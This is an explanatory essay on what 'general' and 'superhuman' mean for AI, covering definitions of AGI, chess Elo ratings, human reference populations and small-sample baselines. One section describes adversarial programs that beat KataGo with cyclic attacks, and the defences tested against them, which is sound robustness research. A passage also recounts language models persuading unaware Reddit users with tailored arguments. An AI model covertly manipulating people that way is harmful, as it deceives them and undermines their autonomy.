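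Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis means something weaker by general intelligence, the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that the design of a general system doesn't rule out any computable task in advance. He called human brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", meaning they come close to the idealised computer that can run any program.

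Human intelligence is general in one sense. In principle, a patient person with enough paper can follow any program's instructions by hand. But suppose a chess program takes a billion simple operations to choose a move. A person doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to make that move, so they could not play chess this way in practice.

Following a program is also much easier than learning one. In the chess example, someone has already written the program. A learner has to find a suitable program from experience, and the number of candidates doubles with each added bit of length. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of 100 bits, and checking a billion of them per second would take 40 trillion years. A practical learner has to try some kinds of program before others, so it will learn slowly when the right program is of a kind it tries late. This is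 the specialisation that Hassabis conceded. His appeal to Turing machines therefore can't show that brains are "extremely general" in practice, and a programmable pocket calculator is also an approximate Turing machine but learns nothing by itself.

Hassabis had a better argument in the same exchange. LeCun had said that humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore enough lines of play. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. His argument is based on what human minds have done with limited time and memory, so it does not depend on an idealised computer. It does not show that humans could learn everything.

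### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026), LeCun and three co-authors turn his objection into a proposal that AI researchers give up AGI as a goal. They reply to Hassabis that, even if brains are roughly Turing machines, finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of possible functions. They argue that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

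Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to medicine. The researchers consider both reasons circular, because defining generality by what humans do guarantees that humans have it. They think even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that play far better are not hard to write.

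They then test existing definitions of AGI against three requirements. A definition should describe something possible, be consistent, and let researchers measure progress.

| What the definition asks for | Requirement it fails | Reason that Goldfeder and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| The versatility and skill of a well-educated adult | Consistency | Human thinking isn't general |
| Almost any cognitive task that humans can do | Consistency | It leaves out physical tasks and tasks beyond humans |
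| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) | Consistency | Chollet himself calls humans general only in a limited sense |
| Many tasks at or above human level | Possibility | No finite system could perform so well at so much |
| Achieving goals in all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Possibility | No finite system could be strong in so many environments |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Measurability | Testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks |

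In ordinary use, "general" rarely means "completely general", though the complaint about consistency assumes that it must. A general hospital treats many illnesses but not all, and people don't find its name contradictory. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the reply that they are arguing about words, and answer that words matter when they define the goal of a field. They have a point, because a field that treats humans as the model of generality may neglect useful tasks that no human can do.

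The objection that general intelligence is impossible is weaker. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem and add that a finite amount of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. But the theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because that measure gives simpler environments more weight, and an agent can get a score without reaching the top of their scale. The energy argument also assumes that tasks have nothing in common. Learning to read helps with law, medicine and cookery, so the effort does not have to be repeated for each.

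Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress towards SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is similar to Chollet's idea, but they reject his advice to use humans as the benchmark.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to reach superhuman performance first. AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes by concentrating on that single task, and they doubt that an AI trained both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either. Training on several tasks at once can help if the tasks share structure, but it can also make a system worse when they compete for its capacity. They make an exception for a broad system that sends each task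 to a specialised part of itself. This makes their prediction hard to test, because they could describe any successful broad system as a set of specialists.

They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan. They are sceptical of language models that produce text one piece at a time, because small errors accumulate. If each piece had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 500-piece text would have less than a 1 per cent chance of containing no errors. However, this calculation assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes, and models that reason at length often do.

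### Whether the substitute avoids the problem

The definition of SAI doesn't use the word "general", but it requires more generality than most of the definitions it would replace. A system that could learn to beat humans at every human task would, after enough learning, meet the definition that requires the ability to do almost any cognitive task humans can do. It would go beyond that definition by also learning useful tasks outside the human range.

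Wolpert explains that a version of the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to learning from examples: averaged over all possible functions, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. If the theorem made general performance impossible, it would make general adaptability impossible too. SAI is possible only because it leaves out useless tasks, nearly all of which have no pattern to learn, but anyone defending general intelligence can leave out the same tasks.

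That makes the word "useful" crucial, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave it undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, but say the choice hardly affects their argument. It would affect any measurement, because if usefulness means market value, a small improvement in advertising counts for a lot, while unpaid care for a relative may count for nothing.

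Speed of learning, like performance, has to be measured on a list of tasks. Suppose one system masters 90 of 100 tasks in a day and never learns the other ten, while another takes a month but masters all 100. Speed alone does not determine which is more adaptable. The examiner must also decide whether to count hours, examples or computing power, and what each system may know beforehand, which was already a difficulty for Chollet's formula. "Superhuman" also still requires a comparison with people, even though Goldfeder and colleagues want to stop using human performance as the standard. Their proposal is a reasonable goal for research, particularly because it considers tasks that people can't do, but it has the same gaps as the definitions they criticise.

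### Human-level is different from general

Yampolskiy had distinguished human-level AI from general AI six years earlier. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI and invites the public to try it. The system can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number. Its makers explain that most people can't do these things either, so the system is human-level, as they claimed. An AI that matched humans exactly would share their weaknesses, so one without them would be more than human-level.

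Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans are not general by this definition because they cannot learn some tasks that other agents can, such as reading a person's habits from their retina. Other animals are not general either. Dolphins, elephants, mice and humans can learn some of the same things, but humans cannot learn everything the others can.

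By this definition, a general AI could do everything a superintelligence could, so Yampolskiy treats the two as the same. He concludes that AI would become superintelligent as soon as it became general, but this follows only from how he defines the terms. Most people who predict AGI mean a system that roughly matches humans, and no definition can establish how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

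LeCun's standard may also be impossible to meet. Leike and Hutter showed that for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes a rival. If "general" means able to do whatever any agent can do, LeCun is right that nothing is general.

### Generality as a matter of degree

The term is more useful as a comparison. Chollet, in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, describes general intelligence as a spectrum and separates the tasks feasible in our universe from the much larger set covered by the no-free-lunch theorem. On that view, humans can be very general relative to the work people do, less general relative to every useful task, and hardly general at all relative to every possible function. Hassabis and LeCun can therefore agree on most of the facts about human minds and still disagree about whether to call them general, because Hassabis focuses on how much people have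 learned and LeCun on how much they can't do.

Some comparisons of generality are easy. A program that plays chess and Go is more general than one that matches it at chess but can't play Go, however much weight each game gets. Most comparisons are harder because each side can do something the other can't. Dolphins navigate by echoes and humans write contracts, while AI systems outperform people in some domains and fall short in others. To decide which is more general, an evaluator has to specify which problems count, how much each one counts, and how much time, data and equipment each solver may use.

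## What superhuman means within a single domain

A chess program only has to win at chess, so nobody has to decide how much algebra or medical diagnosis should count. But "superhuman" can still mean that the program beats the world champion slightly more often than it loses, that it wins almost every game against the champion, or that it plays perfectly.

### Levels of performance

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* defines five levels of performance within a domain. A related Arbital article, *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, defines another, which the table calls "efficient".

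| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Worse than most humans | Chess programs in 1966, compared with masters |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others | A chess program on a home computer in 1991, compared with strong amateurs |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time | AlphaGo in 2016, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
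| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin | Today's chess engines |
| Efficient | Makes no real error that a given person could systematically predict | A modern chess engine, relative to an ordinary player |
| Optimal | Impossible to improve on | The best draughts program since 2007 |

An efficient system can still make mistakes. Arbital compares it to the price of a heavily traded share, which may be wrong, although hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction. An ordinary player who sees a chess engine make a move that looks bad should conclude that the move is better than it looks, but a grandmaster with hours to study the position might be right to call it a mistake.

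The levels therefore don't always come in the order of the table. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in an afternoon, so a program that plays it perfectly is optimal but not superhuman. A chess engine can be strongly superhuman without being efficient relative to a grandmaster. For example, engines have long had trouble with fortresses, rare positions where the weaker side has a defence that can't be broken down. An engine may count its extra pieces as a winning advantage when a master can see the game will be a draw.

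How far a system can surpass people depends on how much room the domain leaves above them. Tic-tac-toe leaves none, and draughts leaves little, since the champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and 1995. The possible margin also depends on the measure. A careful person can get every sum in a short arithmetic test right, so a computer can't beat them on accuracy, but it can be billions of times faster. Yudkowsky points out that a superintelligence might still win a real game of tic-tac-toe by sabotaging its opponent. It would then be using abilities from outside the game, so we would learn nothing about tic-tac-toe from its win.

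### How far ahead chess engines are

Chess organisations rank players with the Elo system, which gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating R<sub>A</sub> and player B has R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

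Players with equal ratings should average half a point each per game. A player who is 400 points ahead should score ten times as much as the opponent, or about 0.91 per game, and each additional 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. After each game, the system raises a player's rating if they did better than expected and lowers it if they did worse.

The best human chess player has an Elo rating of about 2837, and the best engines have ratings of about 3700. That gap gives the human an expected score of about 0.7 per cent against them, equivalent to one draw and 71 losses in 72 games. Deep Blue had an estimated rating of only about 2850. The same human would have an expected score of 48 per cent against it, so Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov did not make it strongly superhuman.

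The figure of 0.7 per cent is uncertain because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every engine's rating would change the predictions for games against humans but not for games between engines. Only games between people and engines can show how the two sets of ratings relate, and top players have little reason to play serious games that they expect to lose. Engines would still be far ahead if their ratings were off by 200 points. The human's expected score would be about 2.2 per cent if the engine ratings were too high by that amount, and about 0.2 per cent if they were too low.

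The formula also assumes that one number can predict a player's results against every opponent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Researchers found an exception in Go.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu created in 2019. Its neural network, which learned by playing against itself, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program combines the network with a search that looks ahead. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

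Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits was much stronger than the best human players. They then trained another program, an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary began with a random network and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but it couldn't see the network's internal values. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, and as it began to win, it faced stronger versions and later ones that used more search.

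The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass, then ended the game while it was ahead on points. This was close to a technicality, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against this protected version, and it found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

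This "cyclic" attack won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82 per cent of 50 games against a million visits per move and 72 per cent of 50 games against ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on expensive home equipment. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

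The adversary is a poor Go player, even though its score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo puts it, by the Elo formula, more than 600 points above KataGo and therefore far above every human. *Human games*, a page from the same project, reports that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, which predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo, but amateurs on a public Go server also beat it.

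People can also copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would let a professional beat virtually any opponent. Others have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading Go programs. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the positions involved rarely occur in games between humans, which may explain why nobody had found the weakness in three years of heavy use.

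### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of practice games began from positions in which the attack was under way. Soon afterwards, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring of stones.

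Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo with this defence, along with two others. One was a nine-round arms race, in which they alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual kind paid too much attention to small areas of the board. They trained new adversaries against each program.

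| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

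In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones because it expects to capture one back, which the rules forbid. The two results for KataGo after nine rounds come from different adversaries. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits never won more than about 4 per cent at 4,096, so more search can be a good defence against a particular attack.

The defences made attacks harder, but every defended program could still be beaten. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against an attack it had already met took little compute, but the protection didn't extend to new variations, even ones that look almost the same to a person. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network doesn't cause the vulnerability. The researchers suspect self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots. KataGo has continued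 training since 2024, so these results don't establish how vulnerable the current version is.

### Whether KataGo still counts as superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rejects the label "superhuman" for the strongest Go programs because strong human players can beat them. Yudkowsky's definitions, taken literally, support this conclusion. Even a weakly superhuman system must be better than all humans most of the time, and Pelrine won more than nine in ten games against KataGo.

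The researchers who discovered the weakness still use the word "superhuman", but they qualify it. In *Scientific American*'s "Can AI Be Superhuman?", Adam Gleave, a co-author of both studies, says that the team has started calling such programs "typically superhuman". Wu describes them as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". KataGo is still better than any professional at Go as people normally play it, and knowing one trick doesn't make Pelrine a better player than the world champion.

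A defender of the label could add that the test was unfair, because nobody can make a fixed copy of a human champion and train against it for thousands of days of computing time. If somebody could, they might find similar weaknesses. This is a reasonable point about how the attack was discovered, but it doesn't account for how easily people could repeat it afterwards. A human champion who lost a ring of stones would look out for rings in the next game, while KataGo's network stays the same until its developers retrain it. Tseng and colleagues also use a stricter test, which a program fails if an opponent can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would not. All of the defended programs failed.

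The gap between average and worst-case performance matters most when someone can choose the problems. *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, an online discussion, makes this point about games. Suppose a program plays well from 95 per cent of positions and badly from the rest. It will lose occasionally if the bad positions come up at random, but it may lose every time if an opponent can steer the game into one of them. A program that reads X-rays usually encounters its weak spots by chance, because patients aren't trying to mislead it. Fraudsters do try to mislead a program that looks for fraud, so its average accuracy on past cases is a poor guide to how it will do against a determined criminal.

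One participant in the discussion suggests reporting both the highest-ranked person whom the system beats at least 40 per cent of the time and the lowest-ranked person who beats the system at least 60 per cent of the time. For most human players, the two would be close in rank. For the KataGo of 2022, the first would be the world's best professional and the second an amateur who knew the cyclic attack. AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, is described in the same discussion as a similar case, because it beat a top professional in normal play but lost to people who used tactics designed against it. Chess engines have no such widely known weakness, which is another reason chess is the clearest example of superhuman performance.

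KataGo is stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, yet anyone who knows the cyclic attack can predict where it will go wrong. This also undermines an early view of Go programs, found in a Future of Life Institute commentary that treated AlphaGo as efficient relative to professionals, meaning that they could not predict its errors. Professionals had thought some of AlphaGo's moves were mistakes, partly because it did not build up a visible lead in territory. The moves turned out to be good, but this could not show that AlphaGo had no predictable errors.

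### How conditions change the verdict

The same network can be below, at or above the level of the best humans, depending on how long it searches. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo without search was comparable to one of Europe's top 100 players. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 visits per move, but their vision transformer needed 32,768 to reach the level of top humans. A claim that a program is superhuman is therefore incomplete without its time limit or computing budget. Similarly, o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1 meant less once people knew how much each puzzle had cost.

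A Go match in July 2026 shows how much the terms of a contest matter. Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, beat KataGo 2–1, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points according to the Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time per game, plus 30 seconds per move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. His win is therefore not directly comparable to the even games of a decade earlier, when Lee Sedol lost 1–4 to AlphaGo in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 0–3 to it in 2017.

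Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points by avoiding fights and securing territory. In the two games he won, KataGo took back roughly 12 and 6 of the 17 points he had started with. The result fits the view that KataGo is still superhuman in even games and gives a rough idea of the margin. Professionals used to say they would need a handicap of about three stones against a perfect player, so a lead of around two stones may be a large part of the maximum possible. Three games are too few to settle this, and KataGo could have used more time.

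Handicap games can also test something other than the usual skill. A chess engine that starts without its queen faces positions that never arise early in a normal game, and its network may not have been trained on them. If a person beats it, the handicap was large enough, but the engine may have lost partly because the positions were unfamiliar and not only because it was missing a queen.

Restricted rules can make a domain much smaller. In April 2019, a system from OpenAI beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five players who each control a different hero. It also won more than 99 per cent of its games against the public. Players could choose from only 17 heroes, while the full game had more than 100. The number of possible sets of ten heroes for a match is 19,448 with 17 heroes to choose from, compared with about 17 trillion with 100. The heroes'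 abilities combine in different ways, so skill with 17 heroes is weak evidence of skill with all of them. The system was superhuman at the restricted game, but OpenAI did not show that it was superhuman at Dota 2 as professionals play it.

Unlike a game of Dota 2, persuasion has no agreed measure of success. In one experiment on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, language models did better than most human commenters. The models could read users' earlier posts and tailor their arguments to them, and the users did not know they were talking to machines. Even if we accept the result, it leaves open whether the models could change a deeply held view or persuade someone who knows an AI is making the argument. People may also say they have changed their minds without acting differently. A system could be better than any human at getting strangers to donate five dollars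 and worse than most at getting a friend to enter rehab, so whether it is "superhuman at persuasion" depends on which outcome we choose to measure.

### What a claim should specify

A claim that a system is superhuman in one domain should specify:

- the task, including its rules and any restrictions on them;
- the conditions for both sides, such as time, cost, equipment and what each knows about the other;
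- the measure of success, and who or what decides the result;
- the margin, with some indication of how uncertain it is and how much room the domain leaves above human performance;
- the reliability of the advantage, including how the system does against people who are looking for its weaknesses.

A claim that a system is superhuman also has to identify the people in the comparison. "KataGo is superhuman at Go" leaves out those people, the version of the system and the conditions of play. A more precise claim is that the 2022 KataGo, with 4,096 visits per move and no handicap, was much stronger than the best professionals in normal play, but lost more than nine games in ten to an adversary trained to exploit it.

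## Which humans a system is compared with

Researchers can compare a chess program with the world champion, but for most abilities, such as summarising a contract or spotting pneumonia on an X-ray, nobody knows who is the best in the world. They therefore usually compare an AI system with a group of people, called the reference population, and report the system's percentile, which is the percentage of the group it outscores. The same score can give a high percentile in one group and a low percentile in another.

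### The Levels of AGI scheme

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a common vocabulary for such comparisons. It classifies systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does at that level.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
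|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
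| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None yet (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues assign a general system a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, but they don't specify the tasks or what share of them it must pass. Their ratings of general systems date from September 2023, so they don't apply to today's models.

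Deep Blue and AlphaGo are only at level 4 even though both beat champions. This is reasonable, because winning one match against a champion doesn't establish that a program is better than everyone. The step from level 4 (the 99th percentile) to level 5 (better than everyone) is also larger than it looks. In a profession with 100,000 members, 1,000 people could still outperform a system at the 99th percentile.

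Morris and colleagues use "skilled adults" to mean adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Leaving out people who can't do the task at all is reasonable, but they don't specify how much skill a person needs to be included. For medical diagnosis, the skilled adults could be everyone with some medical training, all doctors, or only specialists in the disease.

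The levels also mean different things for different tasks. A "Competent" robot surgeon would have to meet a much higher standard than a "Competent" self-driving car, because the median brain surgeon has gone through years of selection and training, while the median licensed driver is an ordinary person.

Morris and colleagues don't always keep to their reference population. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. This reasoning compares it with the general public, and "most people" could mean far fewer than 90 per cent. Professional illustrators would be a harder test. Morris and colleagues say their placements are approximate, but this one shows how easily the reference population can change without anyone noticing.

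### One score ranked three ways

Suppose an AI system scores 65 out of 100 on a first-aid test, and we know how three groups of people score. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve, and about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

| Reference population | Average score | Standard deviation | Position of a score of 65 | Percentile | Score needed for the 99th percentile |
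|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 10 | 1.5 standard deviations above average | 93rd | 73 |
| People with a first-aid certificate | 65 | 8 | Exactly average | 50th | 84 |
| Paramedics | 79 | 7 | 2 standard deviations below average | 2nd | 95 |

On DeepMind's scale, the system would be Expert compared with all adults, Competent compared with certificate holders, and below Competent compared with paramedics. All three rankings are correct. The comparison with all adults is relevant to someone who finds an injured stranger and has only passers-by to help, while an ambulance service needs the comparison with paramedics.

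The reference population also affects how large an improvement looks. If a new version of the system scores 79, it rises from the 93rd percentile of adults to above the 99th. Among paramedics, the same 14-point gain moves it from the 2nd percentile to the 50th. Percentiles are ranks, so they change quickly where many people have similar scores and slowly where few do.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

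A well-known dispute about reference populations began in March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and that this score was in about the top 10 per cent.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where GPT-4's reported percentile came from. The exam's administrators don't publish official percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report didn't explain the calculation. The closest match was an unofficial conversion based on the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

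Most candidates take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
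| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez estimated that 31 per cent of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and that 62 per cent score below GPT-4. Leaving out those who failed removes 31 of every 100 candidates. Of the 69 who remain, 31 scored below GPT-4, which is 45 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead.)

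For the first-time candidates' figures, Martínez assumed a normal distribution and had to estimate its spread, so they could be off by a few points. The main criticism doesn't depend on them, because July candidates are clearly a stronger group than February ones. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who originally tested GPT-4 rejected the conclusion.

GPT-4's score was uncertain. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6 per cent of answers correct compared with 75.7 per cent in the original study. The written work was harder to check. The original graders were lawyers, but they didn't report using the official marking guidelines or having the training that bar examiners receive. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from successful candidates in Maryland, whose exact marks were unknown.

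The best reference population depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam needs no percentile, because its score of 298 is above the pass mark. For the claim that GPT-4 rivals lawyers, people who passed are a better comparison than people who failed. But most people who passed are at the start of their careers, and Martínez points out that multiple-choice questions on general legal principles don't resemble a lawyer's work.

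### What a small sample can prove

Thousands of people take a bar exam, but many human baselines include only a handful. A system that beats everyone in a small random sample could still have a fairly low true percentile, because the people sampled may happen to be weak performers.

Let q be the share of the whole reference population that the system can beat. The chance that it beats one randomly chosen person is q, so the chance that it beats all n people in a sample is q<sup>n</sup>. If q were so low that this chance was below 5 per cent, the clean sweep would be surprising. The lowest value of q that the result supports at 95 per cent confidence is therefore:

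q = 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Number of people tested, all beaten | Lowest percentile the result supports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5th |
| 4 | 47th |
| 10 | 74th |
| 29 | 90th |
| 100 | 97th |
| 299 | 99th |

Beating four people out of four is not quite enough to establish that a system is better than the median person. To show that it is a Virtuoso in this way, researchers would need it to beat all of 299 randomly selected skilled adults. Only a sample that included everybody could establish that it is better than 100 per cent of humans. Chess ratings solve this problem by identifying the strongest players, but few professions have anything similar.

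The formula also assumes that the sample is random and that each score accurately reflects a person's ability. Volunteers from one university aren't a random sample, and a short test may not measure ability accurately.

A comparison between a neural network and four radiologists shows how much the choice of humans matters. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported that their network could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on 98,637 X-rays and tested it on 420 others. The four radiologists, all from Stanford University, had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience.

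Rajpurkar and colleagues used a measure called F1, which is high only if a reader finds most of the pneumonia cases and raises few false alarms. Their network, CheXNet, scored 0.435, compared with an average of 0.387 for the radiologists. The four radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, so the network did better than three of them and slightly worse than the fourth.

The table's 47th percentile doesn't apply here because it requires four wins out of four. The chance of beating at least three of four random opponents is 4q<sup>3</sup>(1 − q) + q<sup>4</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.25. Even if we treat these four radiologists as a random sample, the result supports only the claim that CheXNet was better than about a quarter of radiologists. A similar calculation puts the upper limit at about the 99th percentile, so the result is consistent with almost any rank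 above the 25th.

Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the network's lead over the average was statistically significant. They tested this by repeatedly drawing new samples from the 420 X-rays while keeping the same four radiologists. The result is good evidence that CheXNet would also beat the average of those four on similar X-rays, but it provides no evidence about how other radiologists would do.

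The test also had no independent diagnoses to serve as an answer key, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader by agreement with the other readers. If CheXNet had found a case of pneumonia that all four radiologists missed, its score would have dropped. A test like this can show that a system reads X-rays much as radiologists do, but not that it reads them far better.

### What published baselines leave out

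A 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues called for more rigour and transparency. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the review as finding that many baselines used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different test questions, or reported no uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the same review when noting that developers sometimes claim a model is "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

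Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of people behind it. Only one mentioned a time limit. The original researchers may have run careful studies, but readers can't tell from the papers.

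McCaslin and colleagues, working with 23 experts, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to describe who the human participants were, how they were recruited, how well they did, how their test differed from the model's, and how the testers got them to perform at their best. These details would let readers see a human baseline's weaknesses. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

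*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) describes its human baseline unusually clearly. The participants were 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, who had completed psychiatry training but were not yet licensed. They answered questions from the same 1,737-question test as the models, with six students randomly assigned to each question. A model that scores above this baseline has therefore outperformed trained students, but the study didn't compare models with practising psychiatrists. If the students shared the work equally, each answered only about 35 questions, which is enough to estimate the group's average well but not to rank a model precisely among individual students.

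Even a large, well-described sample can mislead if the answer key is wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people's responses agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. On questions about whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45 per cent, worse than guessing. Part of the disagreement may come from the format, since people rated each option on a sliding scale instead of choosing one. Still, a model could appear superhuman on such a test by learning the preferences of whoever wrote the key.

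### Ranking systems against educated adults

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a standard reference population in their 2026 framework for measuring progress towards AGI. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (finishing high school in the US). They want a wide range of people who also have the abilities that real work requires, which people usually develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling.

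The tasks would cover ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. A system would get a percentile for each. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world situations. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

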